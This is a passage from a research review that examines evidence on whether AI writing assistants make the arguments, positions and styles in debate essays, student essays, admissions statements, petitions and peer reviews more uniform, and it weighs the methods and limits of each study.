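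About 77% of the models' arguments substantially matched an argument that at least one human contributor had made. But the models made only a small selection of the human arguments, usually broad and cautious ones. In the cleanliness debate mentioned earlier, all five models recommended keeping basic hygiene and giving up the pursuit of total sterility, a position that only two of the nine human writers took.

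Kim and colleagues found a similar gap in 61 forums from Boston Review, a magazine that commissions replies to a lead essay. There, 78.6% of human main arguments were unique, compared with 18.4% of the models' arguments.

The model essays also had less varied supporting arguments and structures. In the newspaper debates, model essays followed a supporting paragraph with a proposal 29.4% of the time, compared with 12.3% for human essays, which more often continued with further support. Human writers tended to use specific cases, such as the flood damage from Hurricane Sandy, while models cited unnamed research or abstract principles.

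Earlier work on more personal writing had similar results. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* reports that Moon, Green and Kushlev (2025) analyzed 2,200 college admissions essays and found that each additional human essay contributed more new ideas than each additional GPT-4 essay. They also tried different prompts and settings to make the GPT-4 essays more varied. However, applicants usually write about their own lives, and a model given no information about an applicant lacks that material. The gap might shrink if applicants supplied their own experiences.

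### Whether the debate comparison is fair

The gap between 65.3% and 3.4% probably overstates how much variety a group of writers would lose. Editors chose the contributors at both publications, and contributors chosen this way are likely to be more varied than a random group. Essays from an open call on the same questions would make a better baseline.

Choosing one representative argument per model also hides any variety within a model's own answers. Suppose all five models make the same argument in 60% of their essays and each of four other arguments in 10%. If researchers choose each model's most common argument, none of the five arguments will be unique. If they instead draw one essay at random from each model, 28% of the arguments will be unique on average. Random draws are closer to what five separate users would experience. Kim and colleagues generated 5,195 essays from the questions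 alone, so they could calculate the unique rate for random draws.

The 3.4% figure is therefore better evidence that different models favor the same answer than that nearly all their essays make the same argument. This still matters for a population of writers, because people who use competing products may receive similar arguments.

Another possible problem is that the models saw the older debates in training. Kim and colleagues checked this with the six most recent Boston Review forums. For each of the three models with a known training cutoff, some or all of these forums appeared after it. In the six forums, 84.0% of human arguments and 35.6% of model arguments were unique. The gap remains large, so memorization can't easily explain all of it. But the models' rate was almost twice their rate across all 61 forums, and six forums are too few to show whether this difference is due to chance.

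### What the models' positions show

Kim and colleagues also compared positions in the 97 debates with two clear sides. They found that 76.1% of human essays took a strong position for or against, compared with 63.4% of model essays. This difference is smaller than the one in arguments, and it depends on an LLM judge that may treat qualified prose as weaker support.

The models' essays were neutral only slightly more often than the human writers' essays. Of the models' essays, 56.1% supported the proposition, 34.5% opposed it and 9.4% were neutral, compared with 49.7%, 43.1% and 7.2% of the human essays. The entropy of these three shares is about 1.32 bits for the models and 1.30 for the human writers, so the models' positions might seem just as varied.

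These shares combine all the debates, however, so they can't show whether positions narrowed within each one. Suppose all the model essays support the proposition in half of the debates and oppose it in the other half. The combined entropy would be 1 bit, the highest possible for two sides, even though no debate contained any disagreement. Researchers would have to calculate entropy within each debate and average the results, using the same number of essays from people and models.

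### Asking a model for different arguments

Kim and colleagues tested whether users can get more varied essays from a model by asking for them. They asked each model for a whole set of essays at once, with central claims, supporting arguments and structures that differed as widely as possible. The share of unique main arguments within each model's set ranged from 45% for GPT to 82% for Gemini, compared with about 62% among human contributors.

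But the models missed some of the human arguments. Each model matched 50% to 55% of the distinct human main arguments, though another small group of people might have done no better. Together, the five models matched 73.9%. They matched 98.1% of the arguments that several human writers had made, but 67.8% of those that only one writer had made.

The combined figure suggests that the models tended to miss the same arguments. On average, 2.45 of the five models (49%) matched each human argument. If each model had an independent 49% chance of finding each argument, the five together would find about 97%. They found 73.9%, so adding more models may recover fewer arguments than one would expect. Some of the arguments they missed may have been so personal or specific that other people would have missed them too.

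This experiment also lets a model avoid arguments it has already used, because it writes several essays in one response. It can't do this when ten pupils separately ask for an unusual argument about phones in schools, so all ten might get the same one. Different models can also produce the same argument. When asked for variety in the Silicon Valley debate, all five included the argument that the movement of technology workers into government was a necessary correction to poor public services. None of the human contributors had made this argument.

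Asking for variety balanced the positions but did not make them much stronger. The share of essays supporting the proposition fell to 49.6%, almost exactly the human figure, but only 66.4% of essays took a strong position.

Another approach is to give the model more information about the writer. Kim and colleagues gave models a human contributor's main argument, an anonymized biography and a description of their tone. They examined 16 debates in which several people and all the models had made the same main argument. When one model wrote on behalf of different contributors, 18.4% of its supporting arguments were unique. This was about twice the rate for essays written from the question alone, but less than half the 41.0% for human writers. Since the contributors shared a main argument, only the biographies and tone descriptions differed between them. Giving the models a few of each writer's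 own reasons might have restored more variety.

Models may return to common arguments partly because developers reward them for doing so. Across 102 debates, Kim and colleagues used six automated evaluators to compare essays whose main arguments also appeared in other essays against essays whose main arguments were unique. All six favored the shared arguments in most debates, although one evaluator's preference was not statistically significant for human essays. Two of the evaluators were reward models, which developers train on human preferences and can use to tune other models. Tuning with such evaluators would encourage common arguments, but the result does not show that the five models came to prefer them this way.

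### Revising finished student essays

A writer who has finished an essay has already chosen a position and arguments, so having a model revise the essay should leave more variety than having it draft one from a question. Abdulhai and colleagues tested this with essays that 86 university students wrote in 2021, before the release of ChatGPT. Each student had argued for or against self-driving cars, received an expert's comments and revised the draft. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku. They told the models to improve the essay generally, make minimal edits, correct the grammar, complete it or expand it.

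The students' own revisions moved their essays' embeddings a short distance in many directions. The models' revisions moved them further and mostly in one direction, into a region that contained none of the human essays. This happened with all three models, even when the researchers asked only for minimal edits or grammar corrections. The shifts were largest when the models completed or expanded the essays.

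The models' revisions also replaced much of the students' vocabulary. Abdulhai and colleagues compared word frequencies before and after revision using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero if two texts use the same words equally often and reaches its maximum if they have no words in common. The students' own revisions typically scored between 0.2 and 0.3. General revisions by Claude Haiku, which changed the essays' meaning least, averaged 0.476, and many by GPT-5-mini scored above 0.7. Even when told to make minimal edits, the models reduced pronoun use by 31% to 56%.

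One student joked that self-driving cars might sound like something from *Back to the Future*. When Gemini expanded the passage, it replaced the film reference with "futuristic fiction". That change affects style more than argument. In other examples, the models changed the writer's conclusion, usually making it more favorable to self-driving cars. Abdulhai and colleagues selected these examples, so the examples don't show how often revision changed an essay's position.

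The expert comments don't seem to explain the large changes, although a model could have followed a comment about content even when the instruction was to correct grammar. The students had the same comments and changed their essays much less. The comments also seem to have reduced the models' shifts, which were larger without them.

### Moving together and moving closer

Embeddings, like positions, can all move in the same direction without moving closer together, so the common shift alone does not show that the group's range of views narrowed.

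A simple formula separates a shift from a narrowing. Let x be an essay's original score on some scale, y its score after revision, and t a target towards which the model pulls every essay:

y = x + λ(t − x) + e

Here λ is the strength of the pull, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), and e is random variation between revisions, with an average of zero. If e is independent of the original scores, the variance after revision is

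(1 − λ)²σ² + τ²

where σ² is the variance of the original scores and τ² is the variance of e. With a pull of 0.5 and no random variation, the variance falls by 75%.

When essays are pulled towards a target far outside the original group, they all move in roughly the same direction, much as they would in a uniform shift. The arrows that Abdulhai and colleagues plotted are therefore stronger evidence that the models changed the average essay than that they made the essays more alike. To measure narrowing, researchers could use the full embeddings to calculate the mean similarity among the 86 drafts, among the students' revisions and among each model's revisions. They would also need to code the positions and arguments separately.

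### Which features narrow under revision

*Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* shows the pull toward similarity more clearly, though mostly in essay structure. The study used 1,375 student essays from a public dataset, about half on car-free cities and half on the US Electoral College. GPT-5-mini rewrote each essay three times, with a different prompt each time and no further conversation. It also wrote 1,375 essays from the topics and source materials alone. Including the originals, the study had five groups and 6,875 essays. No student saw or approved the rewritten versions.

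One prompt was simply to improve the essay. Another was to strengthen the argument's structure, add counterarguments and rebuttals, and keep the student's perspective. The last was to rewrite the essay in the model's own way. A larger model, GPT-5, then scored every essay three times on six features, including overall quality. The table shows how the variance of the other five features changed.

| Feature | "Improve" | "Strengthen the argument" | "Rewrite in your own way" |
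|---|---|---|---|
| Cohesion (how well the parts connect) | −78% | −68% | −69% |
| Originality of structure | −36% | −29% | −52% |
| Depth of argument | −47% | +89% | −52% |
| Perspectives within the essay | +30% | +4% | +46% |
| Movement between abstract and concrete | +36% | +41% | +31% |

The results for cohesion fit a strong pull towards a target. With the simple request to improve, the least cohesive third of the original essays rose from an average of 2.09 to 4.07 on a scale from 1 to 5. The middle third rose from 2.92 to 4.09, and the most cohesive third from 3.49 to 4.12. The difference between the top and bottom thirds shrank from 1.40 to 0.05. In the formula above, this implies a pull of about 0.96 towards a score of roughly 4.1.

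A pull this strong also means that the remaining variation has little to do with the students. The revised essays still differed somewhat in cohesion, with a standard deviation of 0.22. If the relationship between original and revised scores was linear, differences between the original essays would account for less than 1% of the remaining variance, so a teacher could learn almost nothing from the revised scores about how cohesive the originals had been.

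Many readers would accept this loss in exchange for better cohesion, since the students' essays were often fragmented. Losses in the depth or range of arguments would be more worrying, and the results on those depend on the prompt.

Depth of argument varied less after the two general prompts but more after the specific request to strengthen the argument. The study concludes that specific instructions make the model respond more closely to each student's essay. But the essays GPT-5-mini wrote without a student's essay varied almost as much in depth, with a mean score of 3.37 and a standard deviation of 0.35, compared with 3.36 and 0.37 after the specific request. The extra variation might therefore come from the model instead of the students. The correlation between the essays' original and revised scores would help settle this.

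The same problem affects the scores for perspectives, which had a standard deviation of 0.51 in the students' essays and 0.58 in those the model wrote alone. GPT-5 scored how many viewpoints each essay included and how well it combined them, so the scores can't show whether the group as a whole covered more viewpoints.

The students' average score for perspectives was also only 1.62, close to the minimum of 1, so scores had little room to vary below the average. Higher averages after revision could have increased the variance for this reason alone. The variance rose for essays about the Electoral College but hardly changed for those about car-free cities.

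All these scores come from a model in the same family as the one that revised the essays, and the researchers leave a comparison with human experts to future work. The scoring model might give higher scores to a familiar kind of cohesion. That bias is less likely to explain why very different essays ended with nearly the same score, unless GPT-5 doesn't detect differences in cohesion among polished texts.

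### When style narrows but meaning seems to remain

Of these studies, *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026) gives the strongest impression that revision leaves content alone. In one part, three older models (GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro) rewrote 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 scientific abstracts, all from before ChatGPT's release. The prompts asked for neutral changes, such as rephrasing the text or correcting its grammar.

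In the significant results that the paper highlights, the variance of a score for writing complexity fell by 21% to 50%. Its full table has twelve comparisons. The variance fell significantly in ten of them, though by only about 18% in one, and fell in another by an amount that was not significant. In the twelfth, Llama's grammar corrections increased the variance among scientific abstracts by about 23%. The pattern is fairly consistent, but the score measures how complex the writing is, not what it argues.

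Sourati and colleagues checked whether the meaning had changed by comparing the embedding of each text with that of its rewritten version. The cosine similarity was above 0.95 in 87% of cases. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release about the study, reports that models make writing styles more similar without changing the overall meaning.

This is reasonable evidence that the rewritten texts stayed on the same subject and kept most of their content. It is weaker evidence that they kept the same positions, since a rewrite can reverse a text's conclusion while barely changing its embedding. Even if each text stays close to its original, the group can lose a great deal of variety.

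For example, suppose that ten essays on phones in schools have embeddings of length 1, and that every pair has a similarity of 0.90. A model replaces all ten with the same essay, whose embedding points towards the centre of the group. The similarity between each original essay and its replacement is then

√((1 + 9 × 0.90)/10) = √0.91 ≈ 0.954

Every essay would pass a threshold of 0.95, even though the essays are now all the same. Nothing this extreme happened to the Reddit stories, which had different plots to begin with. But the example shows why researchers need to compare the rewritten texts with one another as well as with their originals.

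The contrast with Abdulhai and colleagues is therefore smaller than it first appears. An essay about self-driving cars takes a side that revision can change, which a scientific abstract or a story usually doesn't. The studies also used different models, prompts and measures. Neither study counted how many distinct arguments a group made before and after revision.

Sourati and colleagues also tested whether classifiers could still infer facts about the writers from the rewritten texts. The classifiers' accuracy, measured by F1 (a score that combines how many cases a classifier finds with how many of its labels are correct), fell by an average of about six points. For political affiliation it fell from 0.664 to 0.591. Random guessing would give 0.490, so the classifiers kept a little over half of their advantage over guessing. They also mistook more Republicans for Democrats after rewriting.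 This could reflect a change in political content, but the researchers had trained the classifiers on the original texts, so a change in style could also have misled the classifiers.

The researchers then examined individual links between wording and personality. Some weakened clearly, such as the link between gender and negative emotion words, while others barely changed. The correlation between extraversion and pronouns fell only from 0.064 to 0.055, even though only the first figure was statistically significant.

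Sourati and colleagues looked for the same narrowing in texts that people had published between 2018 and 2024. The variance of writing complexity declined after ChatGPT's release among Reddit stories, local news articles and computer science abstracts. Among the abstracts, it was already falling before the release and then fell almost three times as fast. Estimated AI use helped predict later changes in variance for the stories and abstracts but not for the news. Other changes over those years could have contributed, and because the texts were on different subjects, they can't show whether people took fewer positions on the same question.

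### How much accepting the text matters

These studies suggest that the pull is strongest when the model writes from only a question, and that it can remain strong when the model revises a finished essay. The pull also varies between features of the writing. GPT-5-mini almost erased the students' differences in cohesion, but there is no comparable estimate of the pull on their positions.

A writer can resist the model's influence by rejecting its text. The ten unassisted essays in this report's first table have positions of 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6 and 6 on a scale from 0 to 10. Suppose a model moves every essay halfway towards 6.

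| What the writers do | Average position | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Keep their own essays | 4.0 | 2.00 |
| All accept the model's version | 5.0 | 0.50 |
| The two at position 2 refuse and the rest accept | 4.6 | 1.94 |

If everyone accepts the revision, the variance falls by three-quarters. If only the two writers whose essays would change most refuse it, the variance is almost as high as before. The other eight still move closer together, but the two who refused end up further from them.

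The result would be different if the writers most willing to refuse a revision were those whose essays changed least. If only the two writers at position 6 kept their own essays, the variance would still be 0.50, because the model would not have moved those essays. The effect on a group therefore depends on how many writers refuse a revision and on which writers notice that it has changed their meaning.

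A study could measure whether AI revision narrows the range of views a group expresses by having a model revise each writer's finished essay and letting the writer accept or reject each change. Researchers would then compare the range of positions and arguments across the originals, the full revisions and the versions the writers approved. The difference between the full revisions and the approved versions would show how much variety writers preserve by rejecting changes.

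## Writing collected outside experiments

Experiments show how an assistant can change a group's texts, but not whether ordinary writing has changed in the same way. To find out, researchers have studied texts that people wrote for their own purposes, such as university applications, petitions and reviews of scientific papers. Very few of these studies measure the positions or arguments in the texts.

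### Two designs and their assumptions

Researchers can compare texts written before and after an assistant became available. They don't need to know who used it, which helps when writers hide their use, but writers who didn't use it dilute the measured effect. Researchers must also assume that, without the assistant, the writers, the questions and the events people wrote about would have stayed the same.

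Researchers can run recent texts through an AI detector, a program that tries to tell machine-written text from human text, and compare the texts it flags with the rest. All the texts come from the same period, so changing events are less likely to explain differences between the two groups. But this design assumes that the detector labels texts correctly, and that people who used AI would otherwise have written much like people who didn't.

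### College admissions essays

The largest before-and-after study covers personal statements, the essays in which applicants to US universities write about themselves. Its first version, *Impersonal Statements*, followed a plan registered in advance and compared essays by 83,160 applicants from before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The latest version, *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening* by Moon, Kushlev and colleagues, covers 372,793 applicants.

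The researchers measured diversity among the words in an essay, among its sentences, and between whole essays. After ChatGPT's release, applicants used more varied words, but the sentences within each essay expressed more similar ideas, and the essays became more alike.

Both results can be true because a text can have a rich vocabulary that other texts share. Suppose one applicant writes 20 words about repairing cars with an uncle, and another writes 20 words about cooking for a grandmother. Each uses 12 different words, two of which appear in both passages. An assistant then rewrites the passages so that each has 16 different words. They now share ten words, such as "resilience" and "perspective", so the passages are more alike even though each is more varied.

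Readers don't seem to notice the loss. Moon and colleagues found that raters judged the later essays more creative because their words were more varied, even when the raters considered many essays together.

An intermediate version of the study, *LLM-Era College Admissions Essays Exhibit Paradoxical Semantic Trends*, reports that earlier trends and the pandemic do not explain the change. The researchers also ran controlled experiments in which, according to the Greek newspaper To Vima, students uploaded essays from before 2022 and used AI either to revise them or to write new ones. Both uses produced the same pattern, but revision kept the essays more distinct from one another.

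Checks on earlier trends can't rule out other causes that came after ChatGPT's release. In June 2023, the US Supreme Court ended race-conscious admissions but allowed universities to consider what applicants wrote about how race had affected their lives. Starting in late 2023, this may have led more minority applicants to write about similar themes, and the changes in the study were strongest among minority applicants. The experiments still make AI a likely cause, but they don't show how much of the change it explains.

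The study also provides little evidence about viewpoints, because a personal statement rarely takes a side on a disputed question. If more applicants describe a setback as a lesson, their stories become more similar, but the applicants don't necessarily agree more about anything.

### Petitions on Change.org

A before-and-after comparison is more convincing if some people get the assistant later than others. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) used such a delay on the petition website Change.org. In 2023, the site added a tool that drafts a petition from a short description of a cause. Writers in the United States, Great Britain and Canada had full access eleven weeks before writers in Australia.

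The researchers subtracted the change in Australia from the change in the other three countries, a method called difference-in-differences. Anything that affected all four countries equally cancels out. The method assumes that, without the launch, the countries would have continued to follow parallel trends.

The tool raised the mean cosine similarity between petitions from the same week and country by 0.056 (95% confidence interval 0.049 to 0.063), from 0.240. The researchers estimate that over half of the petitions written with access to the tool were AI-generated, so similarity among the AI-generated petitions must have risen by more than 0.056. Raters also judged petitions written with access to be better written and more persuasive, but these petitions were no more likely to attract comments or signatures.

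This is strong evidence that the tool made petitions more alike, but the extra similarity could come from length. The tool lengthened the median petition, originally 110 words, by 49%. In the simple model described earlier, where a text's embedding is the average of its sentences' embeddings, that increase alone would raise similarity from 0.240 to 0.320, a larger rise than the study found. The study's embedding model may not behave this way. Difference-in-differences can't remove the effect of length, because the tool caused the extra length, but comparing petitions of equal length would show whether length explains the rise.

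The study did not measure positions or arguments. After the launch, "stop" and "let" appeared less often in petition titles, and "implement" and "establish" appeared more often. This could mean people were proposing new measures instead of opposing existing ones. But "Stop speeding on our street" and "Implement traffic calming on our street" may express the same wish. To measure positions, researchers would have to find petitions on both sides of the same question, such as a local school's phone ban, and see whether the balance between them changed.

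### Peer reviews of scientific papers

Peer reviews are closer to statements of opinion than petitions or personal statements are. A reviewer takes a position on a paper's merits by scoring it, and argues for that position with praise and criticism. Several people also review the same paper, so researchers can compare their judgements.

Abdulhai and colleagues studied reviews for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. A detector made by the company Pangram had flagged 21% of about 75,000 reviews as AI-generated. The researchers chose about 9,000 papers that each had one human review and one AI-generated review. They needed reviews of the same papers because Pangram found that papers containing more AI text received worse reviews, so comparing reviews of different papers could confuse the effect of AI on the papers with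 its effect on the reviews.

Abdulhai and colleagues write in their abstract that AI reviews gave scores a full point higher than human reviews, but their results section gives averages of 4.43 for AI reviews and 4.13 for human ones, a difference of 0.30. Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) reports similar averages from Pangram's own analysis, about 4.4 and 4.1. Reviewers chose from 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, so a gap of 0.30 is equivalent to about 15% of them picking the next score up. *The AI Review Lottery* (2024) found a gap of 0.14 points at the same conference two years earlier.

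Human and AI reviews also emphasized different things. An LLM judge classified 17% of human reviews as praising a paper's clarity, compared with about 12% of AI reviews. Human reviewers were 58% more likely to criticize a lack of clarity and 32% more likely to comment on a paper's relevance. AI reviews were 136% more likely to discuss reproducibility and 84% more likely to discuss scalability.

These are differences in averages, so they don't show that AI reviewers' judgements were narrower. A shift in emphasis can even make a group's criteria more varied. Suppose human reviewers' comments are 40% about clarity, 30% about significance, 20% about reproducibility and 10% about scalability, while the corresponding shares for AI reviews are 25%, 25%, 30% and 20%. The AI reviews would focus less on clarity and significance, but their criteria would be more varied, with an entropy of 1.99 bits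 compared with 1.85. The gap in average scores doesn't measure spread either. If AI wrote a fifth of the reviews, the gap would add only about 0.015 to the variance of all the scores.

The design includes only one AI review per paper, so it can't measure how much AI reviewers agree with one another. That would require papers with at least two reviews of each kind. If AI reviews were distributed at random, about one in six papers with four reviews would have exactly two of each kind, so the conference probably has thousands of such papers.

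*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) examines agreement more directly, using all 75,800 reviews from the same conference and new reviews that AI agents wrote for 60 of the papers. It finds that AI reviewers lack the diversity of perspectives in human peer review.

### A field study of arguments

*Twice-Told Critiques* (2026) is a rare field study that measures arguments. It tracks how much the critiques in different ICLR reviews of the same paper overlap. The overlap was 9.1% in 2025, 12.0% in 2026 and 21.3% in 2027. The rise from 2026 to 2027 was between 8.9 and 10.4 percentage points in every analysis the researchers tried.

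Meanwhile, the text similarity between reviews of the same paper hardly changed, at 0.65 in 2026 and 0.66 in 2027, so a study that measured only text similarity would have missed the largest increase in shared critiques. Similarly, the admissions essays converged in content even though they used a greater variety of words.

This is the best field evidence so far that a group's arguments have narrowed, but the comparison over time doesn't show that AI caused the change. The number of papers in the analysis more than doubled, from 19,461 to 40,559, so the conference probably needed many new reviewers. The papers may also have changed. If more authors used AI and their papers had the same obvious weaknesses, careful reviewers would notice those weaknesses independently.

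Withdrawn papers are a less serious problem. By the time the researchers collected the data, 29% of the 2026 papers had been withdrawn, compared with 9% of the 2027 papers. The overlap among the withdrawn 2026 papers was 13.1%, so leaving them out would lower the 2026 figure only from 12.0% to about 11.5%.

The share of critiques about clarity also fell, from 24% in 2020–2022 to 10% in 2027. Authors may have used AI to write more clearly, leaving reviewers less to criticize. Clearer papers can't explain the similar difference that Abdulhai and colleagues found, because their human and AI reviewers read the same papers. Together, the two studies suggest that AI reviewing accounts for at least part of the decline.

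Reviewers should agree when a paper has a serious error, so more overlap between reviews is not always a loss. Comparing reviews of different papers could help show when it is. If reviewers increasingly gave unrelated papers the same criticism, such as a request for more experiments, the overlap would more likely reflect a loss of independent judgement.

### Public comments and opinion articles

No published study seems to have measured positions or arguments in public comments, opinion articles or ordinary student essays both before and after AI writing assistants became common. Researchers have studied other questions about these kinds of writing.

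*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) examined 45,000 opinion pieces from three national newspapers. The opinion pieces were 6.4 times as likely as the same papers' news articles to contain AI-generated text. That makes opinion pages a promising place to look for narrowing, but the study did not measure what the writers argued. *Echoes of Automation* (2025) likewise studied the share of AI text in opinion articles and its linguistic patterns. *Bridging Language Barriers* (Dalaman, Kalay and Kettlewell, 2025) found that the vocabularies of native and non-native English speakers in academic writing had become similarly varied. That finding and the trends in writing complexity that Sourati and colleagues found both concern wording rather than views.

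*DOCKET* (2026) is a benchmark for AI-assisted feedback on proposed US regulations, so it tests systems and does not track public comments over time. Researchers who study real comments will also have to account for mass campaigns, in which thousands of people may send the same letter. If an assistant reworded the letter for each sender, the comments would look more varied but still make the same argument.

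### Errors in detecting AI text

False positives probably had little effect on the ICLR results. NeurIPS, another machine-learning conference, reports that audits of Pangram's detector found a false-positive rate below 0.1%. Given the roughly 59,900 ICLR reviews that the detector classed as not AI-generated, a rate of 0.1% would mean it wrongly flagged about 60 others, less than 1% of the 15,899 it flagged.

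AI reviews that the detector misses are harder to count. If it misses them at random, the flagged and unflagged reviews will differ less than AI and human reviews really do. Suppose every flagged review is AI-generated, but so are 10% of the unflagged ones. A true difference of 0.33 points in the scores would then appear as 0.30.

If a detector's misses are not random, they can instead make AI-assisted texts look more uniform than they are. A detector finds texts that resemble typical AI writing, so it is more likely to miss unusual ones. Suppose AI-assisted texts follow a bell curve on some feature of style, and the detector catches only the half on the more AI-like side of the average. The variance of that feature would be 64% lower among the flagged texts than among all the AI-assisted texts. In a study that used these labels to measure variety of style, the effect of the detector's selection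 would look like homogenization. The same could happen with arguments if people who make unusual arguments also edit the AI's prose more heavily.

### Changes in who writes and what they write about

Reviewers who use AI may differ from those who don't. ICLR required reviewers to disclose AI use, so those who disclosed it, those who hid it and those who avoided AI may also differ from one another. A reviewer with little time might give a generous score and a generic critique with or without AI. Comparing each reviewer's earlier and later reviews would remove these differences between reviewers, but pairing reviews of the same paper does not.

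Before-and-after studies have a similar problem if the mix of writers changes. *The Digital Divide in Generative AI* (2026), a study of 81,663 applications to a selective university, cites earlier work showing that higher-income students wrote essays with more varied vocabularies. If a university attracted more of these students, the wording of its application essays would become more varied even if no applicants used AI. In *Impersonal Statements*, the pattern appeared in several demographic groups, so a change in the mix of writers is a less likely explanation.

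On Change.org, the number of people writing petitions did not change detectably after the tool launched, but the people writing them may have changed. Corpus and colleagues therefore looked at 4,611 people who had written more than one petition. Those who gained access to the tool between their first and second petitions wrote second petitions that were 39% longer, compared with 6% to 7% longer for people whose access had not changed. This is good evidence that the tool changed how individuals wrote, but the comparison covered length and outcomes and did not measure how similar the petitions were to each other.

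Events can also affect one country more than another. Australia held a national referendum in October 2023, during the eleven weeks of the petition study. If many Australians wrote petitions about it, their petitions would have become more alike, and the study would have underestimated the tool's effect. However, the estimate stayed at about 0.05 throughout, and a short-lived event would probably have made it change.

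### Data that could show a change in viewpoints

To study viewpoints, researchers need answers to the same question from many people in each of several years, including some years before 2022. For each question, they could then calculate the spread of positions and arguments in an equal number of texts from each year.

Schools could provide such data if they asked the same essay question every year, both as homework and in a supervised exam written by hand. Suppose the effective number of arguments fell from 12 to 8 in the homework and from 12 to 11 in the exams. The drop of one in the exams could be attributed to other causes, such as a change in the news, so the estimated effect of writing at home with assistants would be a drop of three. This estimate could be too low, because pupils may remember an assistant's arguments when they sit the exam.

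Having pupils rate their agreement with the proposition before writing would also help. If their ratings stayed as varied as before while their essays converged, the assistant would probably have changed what they wrote more than what they believed. If the ratings converged too, at home and in the exam, the cause could be the assistant or something else that changed the pupils' opinions. Knowing when each school gave its pupils access to an assistant would help separate these explanations, much as the delay in Australia did for petitions.
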